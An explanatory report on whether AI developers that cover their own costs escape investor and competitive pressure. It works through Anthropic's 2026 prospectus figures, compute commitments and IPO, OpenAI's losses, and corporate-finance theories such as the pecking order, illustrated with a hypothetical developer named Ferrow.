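# Are AI Developers That Can Fund Themselves under Less Pressure from Competitors and Investors?

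## What does it mean for an AI developer to fund itself, and what pressures might that relieve?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable available at the time. Some, such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), began as independent research groups. Others, such as Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belong to companies that were already rich. All of them need compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting on computing power, with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-center investment.

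For most of their existence, the independent developers spent more than their customers paid them, and investors made up the difference. Executives have also cited money as a reason to move fast. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if the company sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". A developer that can cover its own costs might be able to move more slowly, but it might also just use its revenue to buy more chips.

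An AI developer can bring in more than it spends and still sell shares to investors, as Anthropic did in 2026. In the first half of the year, its business brought in about $3.45 billion more than the company spent on operations and equipment, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public, raising about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and a group of chipmakers and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares alongside the sale. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) called the amount a record. Whether a company in that position is free of pressure from investors or rivals depends a lot on which costs one expects it to cover.

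### Where the money comes from

A developer can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares, which give the buyer a claim on future profits and often a vote. It can also get credit from its suppliers, in arrangements that are sometimes hard to see from outside. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one from 2026, in which a separate entity bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay for them up front. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion of it. The details were spread across four other companies' filings.

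Google DeepMind has a simpler source, its parent's profits. And every developer has customers, who pay subscriptions or fees for use.

Customers may already cover the cost of the models they use. Amodei explained the idea with invented figures in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion training the successor, so it spends $7 billion more than it takes in. On this account, independent developers need outside money mainly because each generation costs so much more than the last, not because the current one sells poorly. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, treat the idea as a claim that still needs checking, and add that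 investors in fast-growing technology sectors typically accept losses now for large profits later.

### Profit, cash and commitments

Developers usually announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculated that Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $65 billion meant about $5.4 billion a month. Run-rate revenue doesn't subtract the cost of making those sales, and it can be much higher than a year's actual revenue if the company grew quickly.

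A hypothetical developer, Ferrow, shows how much the measures can differ. Ferrow's monthly sales rise steadily from $0.5 billion in January to $1.5 billion in December, for a total of $12 billion. It pays $9 billion to rent compute and $2 billion for staff and other running costs. In January it also buys $1.2 billion of servers that will last three years. During the year, customers pay it $1 billion for service it will deliver the following year.

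| Measure | What it counts | Ferrow's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run-rate revenue | December's sales times twelve | $18 billion |
| Revenue | Sales over the whole year | $12 billion |
| Profit | Revenue minus the year's costs, including one third of the price of the servers | 12 − 11 − 0.4 = $0.6 billion |
| Operating cash flow | Cash received from the business minus cash spent running it, before buying long-lived equipment | 13 − 11 = $2 billion |
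| Free cash flow | Operating cash flow minus spending on long-lived equipment and buildings | 2 − 1.2 = $0.8 billion |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the company uses it | $20 billion a year for five years, starting next January |

Ferrow makes a profit and ends the year with $0.8 billion more cash than it started with. Next year, though, its compute bill rises from $9 billion to $20 billion, and its other costs rise to $3 billion. If sales double to $24 billion, it can cover these costs with $1 billion left over. If sales stay at December's pace, it takes in $18 billion (assuming customers prepay as much as before) and falls $5 billion short. After using this year's surplus, it must still raise $4.2 billion from investors or lenders, even though it was profitable a year earlier and has lost no customers. This year's profit and cash flow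 showed no sign of this risk because no payments on the new contracts were due yet.

The terms of such contracts matter as much as their size. Cape Fear Advisors cite an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so Anthropic's firm obligation at any moment is about $4 billion rather than the full price. Tully, by contrast, counted $630 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts and found that the company could not cancel 70% of them by value.

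Profit is also a less reliable sign of restraint in this industry than in most. Developers reserve compute a year or two ahead, and Amodei told Patel that they make a profit when they underestimated demand and a loss when they overestimated it. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want more than expected, the company moves chips from research to serving them, and profit rises while research shrinks. So a surplus may only mean that the company could not get the compute it wanted. Anthropic's results later in 2026 fit this explanation, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the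 change to the extra short-term compute.

### Three strengths of self-funding

Self-funding means paying for current operations and planned growth from revenue, without new money from investors or lenders. People also use the term more loosely, so it helps to distinguish three versions by how much each requires of the company.

The weakest form of self-funding is covering current costs, as Ferrow does and Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. A developer at this level could survive a year in which nobody would lend to it or buy its shares, provided it could postpone growth and get out of its contracts.

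Covering committed growth is harder, and judging whether a developer can do it requires a forecast of its revenue. Ferrow can do it if its sales double. Amodei gave Patel a larger example, in which a company expects $1 trillion of revenue, buys $1 trillion a year of compute to match, and goes bankrupt if revenue is only $800 billion. A developer can lose this kind of self-funding by overestimating its revenue, so one that buys compute cautiously can keep it longer than one that has the same sales but buys more aggressively.

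In the strongest sense, a self-funding developer can match its fastest-spending rival with its own money. Suppose Ferrow's largest competitor has contracted for $60 billion of compute next year. Even with doubled sales, Ferrow would be $39 billion short of buying as much. Ferrow can't tell from its own accounts alone whether it is self-funding in this sense, because the competitor can raise the amount Ferrow has to match by signing another contract. Some analysts made this kind of comparison in November 2025. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported that they suspected OpenAI could face a cash squeeze because it might need to borrow, while Google, Meta and Microsoft could draw on the cash from their existing businesses.

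### Competitive pressure and investor pressure

Competitive pressure is the loss a company expects if it spends less or moves more slowly than its rivals. Investor pressure is the influence that current or potential funders have on what the company does. A company can face one without the other. If a foundation owned a developer and never asked for a return, the developer would still lose customers to a rival with a better model. A developer with no rivals could still have shareholders who objected to a delayed release.

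Observers of Anthropic have mostly worried about shareholders of that kind. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez in February 2026 that AI investors were desperate for a return. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, wrote shortly before the share sale that a listing would bring new pressure to deliver profits. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested checking whether the people with authority to pause a release keep it after the company misses a revenue target.

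Investors don't always push for scaling, which means spending more on computing power, data and research to get more capable models. A shareholder who wants profit this year may object to the cost of the next model, while one who wants growth will complain if the company spends too little on it. Both are likely to dislike a delayed release, since releases bring in revenue.

Pressure from competitors and pressure from investors reinforce each other. Amodei told Patel that a developer that put all its compute into training and served no customers could not raise money or make compute deals, and so could not buy more compute the next year. Growth attracts capital, which pays for the compute needed to build models that bring more growth. The money each developer raises therefore affects how much its competitors have to spend. Developers also compete for investors. In June 2026, Anthropic filed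 confidentially for its share sale, which Garfinkle (2026) read as a signal that the company meant to go public before OpenAI.

Some investors are also competitors. A strategic investor is a shareholder that is also a supplier, customer or rival. Google supplied the chips that Anthropic leases, bought Anthropic shares in November, and sells Gemini models that compete with Claude. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares carry no vote, so any influence Google gains from the purchase must come from something other than voting.

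Having its own cash can reduce the pressure a developer faces from its investors, but it doesn't stop other investors from funding its rivals. With doubled sales, Ferrow needs no outside money, but its competitor still has $60 billion of compute on order.

### Independence, or a bigger budget?

Revenue is said to make a developer more independent because a company that relies on investors cannot afford a bad quarter just before it needs to raise money. It may also have to accept products or deadlines it would otherwise refuse, while a company with a surplus can wait. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing in March on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, applied this argument to DeepMind, whose sale to Google gave it a parent that "prints cash", something OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on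 ads* (2026) reported that in January Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said he was "a little bit surprised" at how fast OpenAI was putting advertisements into ChatGPT. He said he had no plans for them in the Gemini assistant and warned that rushing could damage users' trust.

That is an example of patience, but a narrow one. Google already earns most of its money from advertising elsewhere. The March article also credits the same combination of Google's resources and Hassabis with a Gemini model that sent OpenAI into a "code red" to keep up. Google's money let DeepMind hold back on advertisements and also work harder to improve its models.

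Amodei's complaints about money also lend the independence claim some support. In February he spoke of "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values". At the time, Anthropic had published no full accounts, and its plan for investors projected profitability in 2028. If the pressure came from fear for the company's survival, a surplus should relieve it. Anthropic makes a more ambitious claim for commercial success. After the listing, a spokesperson said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company wanted to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety too.

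The opposing claim is that revenue only pays for more racing. In February, Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer that made a profit because it had bought too little compute would spend the money on something bigger, and that one that stopped training new models would have perhaps two months before it lost its margins. Amodei accepted much of this. He expects companies to "compete to push their research budgets up", but not to spend everything, because each further dollar of research buys less improvement and because a handful of companies with differentiated products need not compete away their profits.

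Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found stronger support for the racing claim in the October prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic made these statements after its finances improved, so they carry more weight here than anything Amodei said in February. But companies have legal reasons to list every way the business could fail in a prospectus, so the statements are better evidence of what Anthropic thinks could hurt it than of what it would do with spare cash.

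Both camps can accept that a surplus makes bankruptcy less likely. They disagree about what a developer does with the surplus when a rival is about to spend more.

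## Which frontier developers can pay for their own growth?

Of the two best-known independent developers, Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales in the third quarter. Google DeepMind and the AI groups inside Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX can use money from their parent companies' other businesses. How long a developer could go without new funding depends heavily on its compute contracts, and Anthropic's run until 2045.

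### Anthropic's current costs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26, contains the first full accounts. Revenue in the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Tully reports that operations generated $3.93 billion of cash and that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment. That left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, or 21 cents per dollar of revenue.

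Equipment spending was so low because Anthropic has mostly rented its compute, and rent counts as a running cost. Anthropic now plans to buy its own chips for some data centers that other firms operate, and chips and related gear make up around 80% of a data center's cost. Its equipment spending will rise, and free cash flow could turn negative even if customers keep paying more than it costs to serve them.

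The same accounts show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, almost five times revenue. Hardly any of that loss was cash. Anthropic had raised funds through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares gain value, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for the company because it owes its lenders something worth more. If a note converts into 1% of a company valued at $100 billion, it is worth about $1 billion. If the valuation rises to $900 billion, the note is worth about $9 billion, and the company records a loss of about $8 billion without paying anyone. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice. If so, Anthropic will never have to repay them in cash.

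The operating result leaves out these revaluations, so it is a better guide to the business. Rijo gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. That loss includes the shares Anthropic gives its employees, which count as a cost but use no cash. Tully excludes share-based pay and a few other non-cash charges, and arrives at an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than that profit. Customers who pay in advance and suppliers who have not yet sent their bills can both produce such a gap, but a company can't count on either happening again.

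Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion (early reports said $16.8 billion), but operating costs rose 65% to $17.5 billion, leaving a loss of $567 million. Those costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts. The rented compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts at $9.86 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by roughly $600 million. On the company's adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, profit rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

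Anthropic was therefore probably still covering its current costs in September, though by a thinner margin than in June. It also had a large reserve. Tully's figure of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments is for the end of June. By September 30, according to Sean, the company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. The total of $131.9 billion is close to Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion. Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion from an unused credit line, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports $6.2 billion of debt.

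This reserve came from investors, not customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors since its founding, so it still held more than nine tenths of what they had given it. Money from earlier investors lets a company in that position refuse new ones for a while.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $630 billion to $900.9 billion, probably because the October prospectus left the total blank and writers had to add up the contracts themselves. Tully added seven agreements for infrastructure services and equipment leases and got $630 billion. Axios reported $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. On November 2, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according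 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best figure to use because it is the company's own and the most recent.

This total is incomplete. Sean notes that Anthropic expects to use more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but left this cost out of its table of obligations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that purchase commitments, which exclude some of the leases, grew almost sixfold, from $55 billion in December 2025 to roughly $314 billion in the third quarter.

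Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity whether it uses it or not. The 70% of Tully's total that it can't cancel comes to $441 billion. The contracts with the three big cloud companies set these minimums:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can pay less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If it buys less than the minimum, it still pays the difference |
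| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |

If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, for instance, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion and get nothing in return. The contracts with Oracle and SpaceX are also each worth more than $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

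Suppliers bill developers as they deliver capacity, so a late data center postpones the payment. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Such delays bring only partial financial relief, because a developer waiting for chips may have to rent substitutes at short notice, as Anthropic did at considerable expense in the third quarter.

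Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. According to Rijo, about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. Customers this large have the most to gain from switching to a cheaper model, and the third quarter's price cuts suggest that Anthropic already has to work to keep them.

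According to EconoTimes, Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic allows for this by planning its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. A company that plans this way should usually end up with too little compute rather than too much. The $5.0 billion of short-term rentals in the third quarter fits that policy. But Anthropic signed most of its commitments after he described the policy, and it has not published the forecast behind them.

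### Could revenue cover the commitments?

The payment schedule allows a rough test, and it is more useful here than Tully's $630 billion figure because it covers the full $900.9 billion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Subtracting the first year from the 2030 figure leaves $380.9 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year if the payments are even. The last $449.3 billion comes to $30 billion a year. Averaging the total over the whole period would give $47 billion a year and hide the peak between late 2027 and 2030.

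In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, by Tully's figures. In the last quarter of 2025 it had earned less than 70 cents, and in the third quarter of 2026 the ratio slipped to $1.72 because of the expensive short-term rentals. Multiplying each year's commitments by these ratios gives the revenue Anthropic would need to keep its costs in the same proportion:

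| Period | Commitments per year | Revenue needed at $2.08 | Revenue needed at $1.72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $147 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $117 billion | $244 billion | $202 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $30 billion | $62 billion | $52 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To keep the second quarter's ratio, its revenue would have to average more than twice that pace over the coming year and 3.6 times that pace from then until 2030.

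Anthropic could stay solvent with less revenue. Its revenue has to cover its compute commitments and its other costs, mainly staff and sales. Excluding the donation charges, those other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year at that rate. With the $70.7 billion of compute commitments added, Anthropic needs about $93 billion of revenue in the first year to break even.

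Whether Anthropic can pay for its own growth depends on how fast its revenue grows, and plausible forecasts vary enormously. Cape Fear Advisors measured eight growth rates from the prospectus. The slowest, 47% a quarter, would produce about $193 billion of revenue over the next year if it continued. If growth instead keeps slowing as it did between the second and third quarters, so that it soon fades to almost nothing, Cape Fear Advisors forecasts $82 billion. Halving the 47% rate gives a figure in between.

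| Growth after September 2026 | Revenue in the next twelve months | Left after $93 billion of costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47% a quarter | $193 billion | $100 billion |
| 23% a quarter (half the rate) | $118 billion | $25 billion |
| Fading to almost nothing | $82 billion | −$11 billion |

At half the recent growth rate, Anthropic would fall short of the $147 billion implied by the second quarter's ratio, but it would still pay its bills from revenue with $25 billion left over. By the end of that year, its sales would be running at $157 billion a year. That would cover the heavier commitments from late 2027 even if growth then stopped, provided its other costs stayed near $23 billion. If those costs doubled, sales would fall slightly short.

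This scenario is less cautious than it sounds. Growth of 23% a quarter would still more than double quarterly revenue in a year. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its existing commitments. If it kept renting $5.0 billion of compute a quarter at short notice, the extra $20 billion would use up most of the surplus.

In the third case, the commitments would become a serious problem after the first year. Revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, while commitments and other costs would come to $140 billion. Anthropic would lose $56 billion a year, and the cash it held in September would run out in late 2029. Adding the money from November's share sale would cover the losses past the end of 2030, when the committed payments drop.

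Anthropic can probably pay for the growth it has committed to, as long as its revenue roughly doubles and it doesn't add much to those commitments. It added $5.5 billion to them in the eight days between two versions of its prospectus. Even if its growth almost stopped, its cash would last about three years under the commitments it has signed so far. Ortutay wrote on the day of the listing that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more. That seems too pessimistic for the signed commitments, but it may be right for the company's plans, which go beyond its contracts.

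### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet cover its costs. Its audited accounts for 2025 show about $13 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. The adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

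OpenAI's adjusted figures leave out share-based pay, as Anthropic's do, so the two companies' results are roughly comparable:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |
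| Adjusted costs (revenue minus result) | $14.5 billion | $20.9 billion |

Share-based pay would add another $2.6 billion to OpenAI's loss, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. An operating loss also isn't the same as cash used, according to the report. OpenAI may have paid for some of its compute earlier or may not have paid for it yet, and spending on long-lived equipment would add to the cash used.

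OpenAI's losses fell relative to its revenue, from about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. By the same figures, its adjusted costs grew by about 24% over the quarter, half as fast as revenue. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would catch up with costs in a little over a year. This projection is fragile because OpenAI would have to hold back its spending on compute while its sales more than quadrupled.

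OpenAI's revenue has also been hard to establish. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Anyone who used the earlier figure to judge whether OpenAI could afford its contracts would have been far too optimistic. Some of its newer sources of revenue look more solid. Its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of its sales, according to 金融界. Advertising is still small by comparison, and in August OpenAI expected it to bring in about $1 billion a year.

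Comparing the two companies also shows how hard it is to match a competitor's spending without outside money. Anthropic's revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's in the third quarter, but it would still have fallen $3.9 billion short of covering OpenAI's level of spending. OpenAI could outspend a larger competitor because others were willing to fund its losses. As long as they are, Anthropic can't match everything OpenAI does from its own cash flow.

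### Developers with a rich parent

Google, Meta and Microsoft come closest to self-funding in the strongest sense, since they can respond to a competitor's new contract by moving money between parts of the business. An AI laboratory inside such a company is less secure than its parent because it depends on an internal budget, which executives can cut to spend the money elsewhere.

A parent's total spending on data centers also overstates what its own researchers have to work with, because cloud companies build much of that capacity to rent out. On September 30, Amazon's cloud division had about $578 billion of unfilled orders, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments made up about 19% of them. While Anthropic is using the chips it rents, Amazon can't train its own models on them. A company that builds $100 billion of data centers and rents out half of them therefore has a smaller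 lead over Anthropic than it would if its own researchers used them all.

An AI developer's parent company doesn't always have spare cash. xAI can rely on its parent, SpaceX, but SpaceX was still relying on investors itself, and went to the stock market for about $75 billion in June. Ortutay notes that SpaceX's AI division has lost more money than it has made, and Tully describes its equipment spending as "mushrooming".

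SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic, as do Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The minimums in the three cloud contracts average about $34 billion a year, and the $1.25 billion a month that Cape Fear Advisors found in the SpaceX agreement would add $15 billion a year as long as neither side cancels. All four companies develop their own AI models, so they can spend any profit from renting compute to Anthropic on competing with it.

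## Does a developer that covers its costs still have reason to raise capital quickly?

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $117.6 billion in November, although its revenue already covered its current costs in the first half of the year. OpenAI needed money far more, but by early December it had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it had spent the autumn trying to raise. One of the best-known theories in corporate finance predicts roughly the opposite, that a company with another way to pay its costs will avoid selling shares because doing so is expensive.

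### Why a company with cash might avoid selling shares

The theory comes from Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*. They assume that managers know more about their company than outsiders do and act for its existing shareholders. Such managers like to sell new shares when they are overpriced. Investors know this, so they treat a share sale as a bad sign and pay less.

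Suppose Ferrow, the hypothetical developer, can spend $20 billion on a data center that will be worth $24 billion. Its managers know whether the existing business is strong and worth $140 billion, or weak and worth $60 billion. Investors think the two are equally likely, so they value the business at $100 billion, or $104 billion with the project's gain. In return for $20 billion they want 20/124 of the company, about 16%. The original shareholders end up with:

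| Ferrow's existing business | No data center | Data center paid for with new shares | Data center paid for with a loan that Ferrow is sure to repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | $140 billion | $137.5 billion | $144 billion |
| Weak | $60 billion | $70.5 billion | $64 billion |

If Ferrow is strong, selling shares costs its owners $2.5 billion, so with no cash and no lender it would not build the data center, even though the data center is a good investment. A weak Ferrow would sell, and investors can work this out, so when Ferrow announces a sale they conclude that it is weak and value it at only $64 billion.

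A strong Ferrow with $20 billion in the bank avoids the problem, because it can build the data center and keep the whole gain. Companies should therefore spend their own cash first, borrow next and sell shares last. The outside-finance premium is how much more a dollar raised from investors or lenders costs a company than a dollar it already has. Without that cash, a strong Ferrow would give up a stake worth $26.5 billion to raise $20 billion, a premium of 32 cents on the dollar.

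The result depends on how good the investment is. If the data center gained more than about $6.3 billion instead of $4 billion, a strong Ferrow would sell shares as well, and investors would no longer learn anything from a sale. Developers who expect very high returns from compute may be in that position. Actual investors also react more mildly than those in the example. Asquith and Mullins (1986) found in *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution* that American industrial companies' shares fell by about 3% on average when the companies announced a sale.

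A company with cash can also bargain better, since it can turn down a poor offer and wait. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, according to Quartz (2026). The $65 billion it raised in May bought investors less than 7% of the company, but would have bought about 15% at February's valuation. Waiting helps only if the valuation rises, but a company that is about to run out of money can't take that chance.

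### Why it might raise money anyway

The most practical reason to raise capital quickly is that developers have to reserve compute a year or two before they use it. A supplier that builds a data center for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay, and a few billion dollars of annual cash flow is poor security for a $100 billion contract. A large cash balance makes the developer's promise to pay more believable. Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips, which suggests that the lenders did not want to rely on Anthropic alone.

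Investors can also stop buying for reasons unrelated to the company. A developer that waits until it needs money may find that nobody will provide it that year, so it makes sense to raise some while investors are willing. Investors came fairly close to stopping in the autumn of 2026. By October 30, the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below its October 6 record, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, had just fallen 12% in a day, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

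Companies may also sell shares simply because the price is high. Baker and Wurgler (2002), in *Market Timing and Capital Structure*, looked for evidence of this in American companies' debt. For each company, they averaged the yearly ratio of its market value to the accounting value of its assets, giving more weight to the years in which it raised more money. A company that raised $10 billion at a ratio of four and $40 billion at a ratio of eight would have an average of 7.2. Companies with high averages had less debt, and the difference lasted ten years or more. Baker and Wurgler concluded that these companies had sold shares when prices were high and never adjusted their debt afterward.

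Managers say much the same. *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Finance* (Graham and Harvey, 2001) surveyed American finance chiefs and found that about two thirds considered how over- or undervalued their shares were when deciding whether to sell more. It is less certain how long the effects last. *How Persistent Is the Impact of Market Timing on Capital Structure?* (Alti, 2006) found that companies that listed when many others were listing sold more shares than usual, but that the effect on their debt had disappeared within two years. A high valuation may also mean that a company has good investments to make, in which case it would need the money anyway.

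*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) gives a reason to raise capital that involves competitors. In the model, investors can't check how much a company earned, so they threaten to withdraw funding after a bad year to stop managers from hiding profits. But the threat also gives a richer rival a reason to cause a bad year, so that the company loses its funding.

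Say a rival can spend $3 billion on price cuts that raise Ferrow's chance of a bad year from 20% to 60%. Investors always renew Ferrow's funding after a good year, but only half the time after a bad one. The price cuts therefore make Ferrow 20 percentage points more likely to lose its funding. If the rival would earn an extra $20 billion without Ferrow, the price cuts bring it an expected $4 billion, more than the $3 billion they cost. If Ferrow already has enough cash to survive a bad year, the rival would gain nothing from the price cuts and wouldn't make them, so the reserve protects Ferrow even if Ferrow never spends it.

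A developer that relies on nervous investors has the same problem even when a rival means no harm, for example if Google cuts prices because its chips have become cheaper to run.

### How much Anthropic raised

Anthropic (2026) announced the $65 billion round on May 28, when its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. The company planned to spend the money on safety research and on compute to meet growing demand, among other things. Quartz reported that cloud companies had promised about $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier, so about $50 billion was new money. Press reports at the time projected that Anthropic would make its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a marketplace for private shares.

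Anthropic did not need the money from its May round to get through the year. It held $122 billion at the end of June, so without the round it would still have had at least $57 billion, and its business was adding to that. Four days after announcing the round, it submitted a confidential draft prospectus, which it described as giving it the option to go public (Anthropic, 2026). It went public less than six months later.

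Reports of what the November sale raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) gives $81.31 billion, and the larger number in its headline is the same sum in Singapore dollars. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, added the shares that chipmakers and cloud companies bought alongside the public offer. Both articles appeared before the banks that ran the sale used their right to buy more shares at the same price. The final count, which Anthropic published on November 20, explains the differences:

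| Shares sold at $83 each | Number | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original public offer | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares for the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven chip and cloud companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| All shares | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |
| Sold by existing shareholders, who kept the proceeds | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Sold by Anthropic | 1,417 million | $117.6 billion |

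The relevant figure for Anthropic's finances is $117.6 billion, before fees. The $81.3 billion figure excludes the banks' extra shares, so it is the one to compare with other companies' listings if their figures exclude those shares too.

Myers and Majluf's order of preference fits Anthropic badly. By the autumn the company had plenty of cash, little debt and an unused credit line, and it sold shares anyway. This isn't very unusual. Frank and Goyal (2003), in *Testing the Pecking Order Theory of Capital Structure*, found that American companies' share sales followed their need for outside money more closely than their borrowing did, and that the theory fit small companies worst. Anthropic isn't small, but it is young and growing quickly. Most of its compute contracts also work much like debt, because it has to pay even in a bad year. Adding loans would make a bad year more dangerous, whereas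 shareholders don't have to be repaid.

The other half of their theory, that outsiders' money is expensive, fits Anthropic's case better. Its shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times. At the closing price, the shares Anthropic sold would have brought in another $20 billion. By that measure, it gave up about 17 cents for each dollar it raised. The true cost was probably lower, since a buyer of a few thousand shares will often pay more per share than the buyers of 1.4 billion would. Still, a company that worried about the cost of outside money and had no use for the money would have stayed private.

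### How OpenAI's fundraising stalled

At the end of March, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, so OpenAI could count on no more than $87 billion at first.

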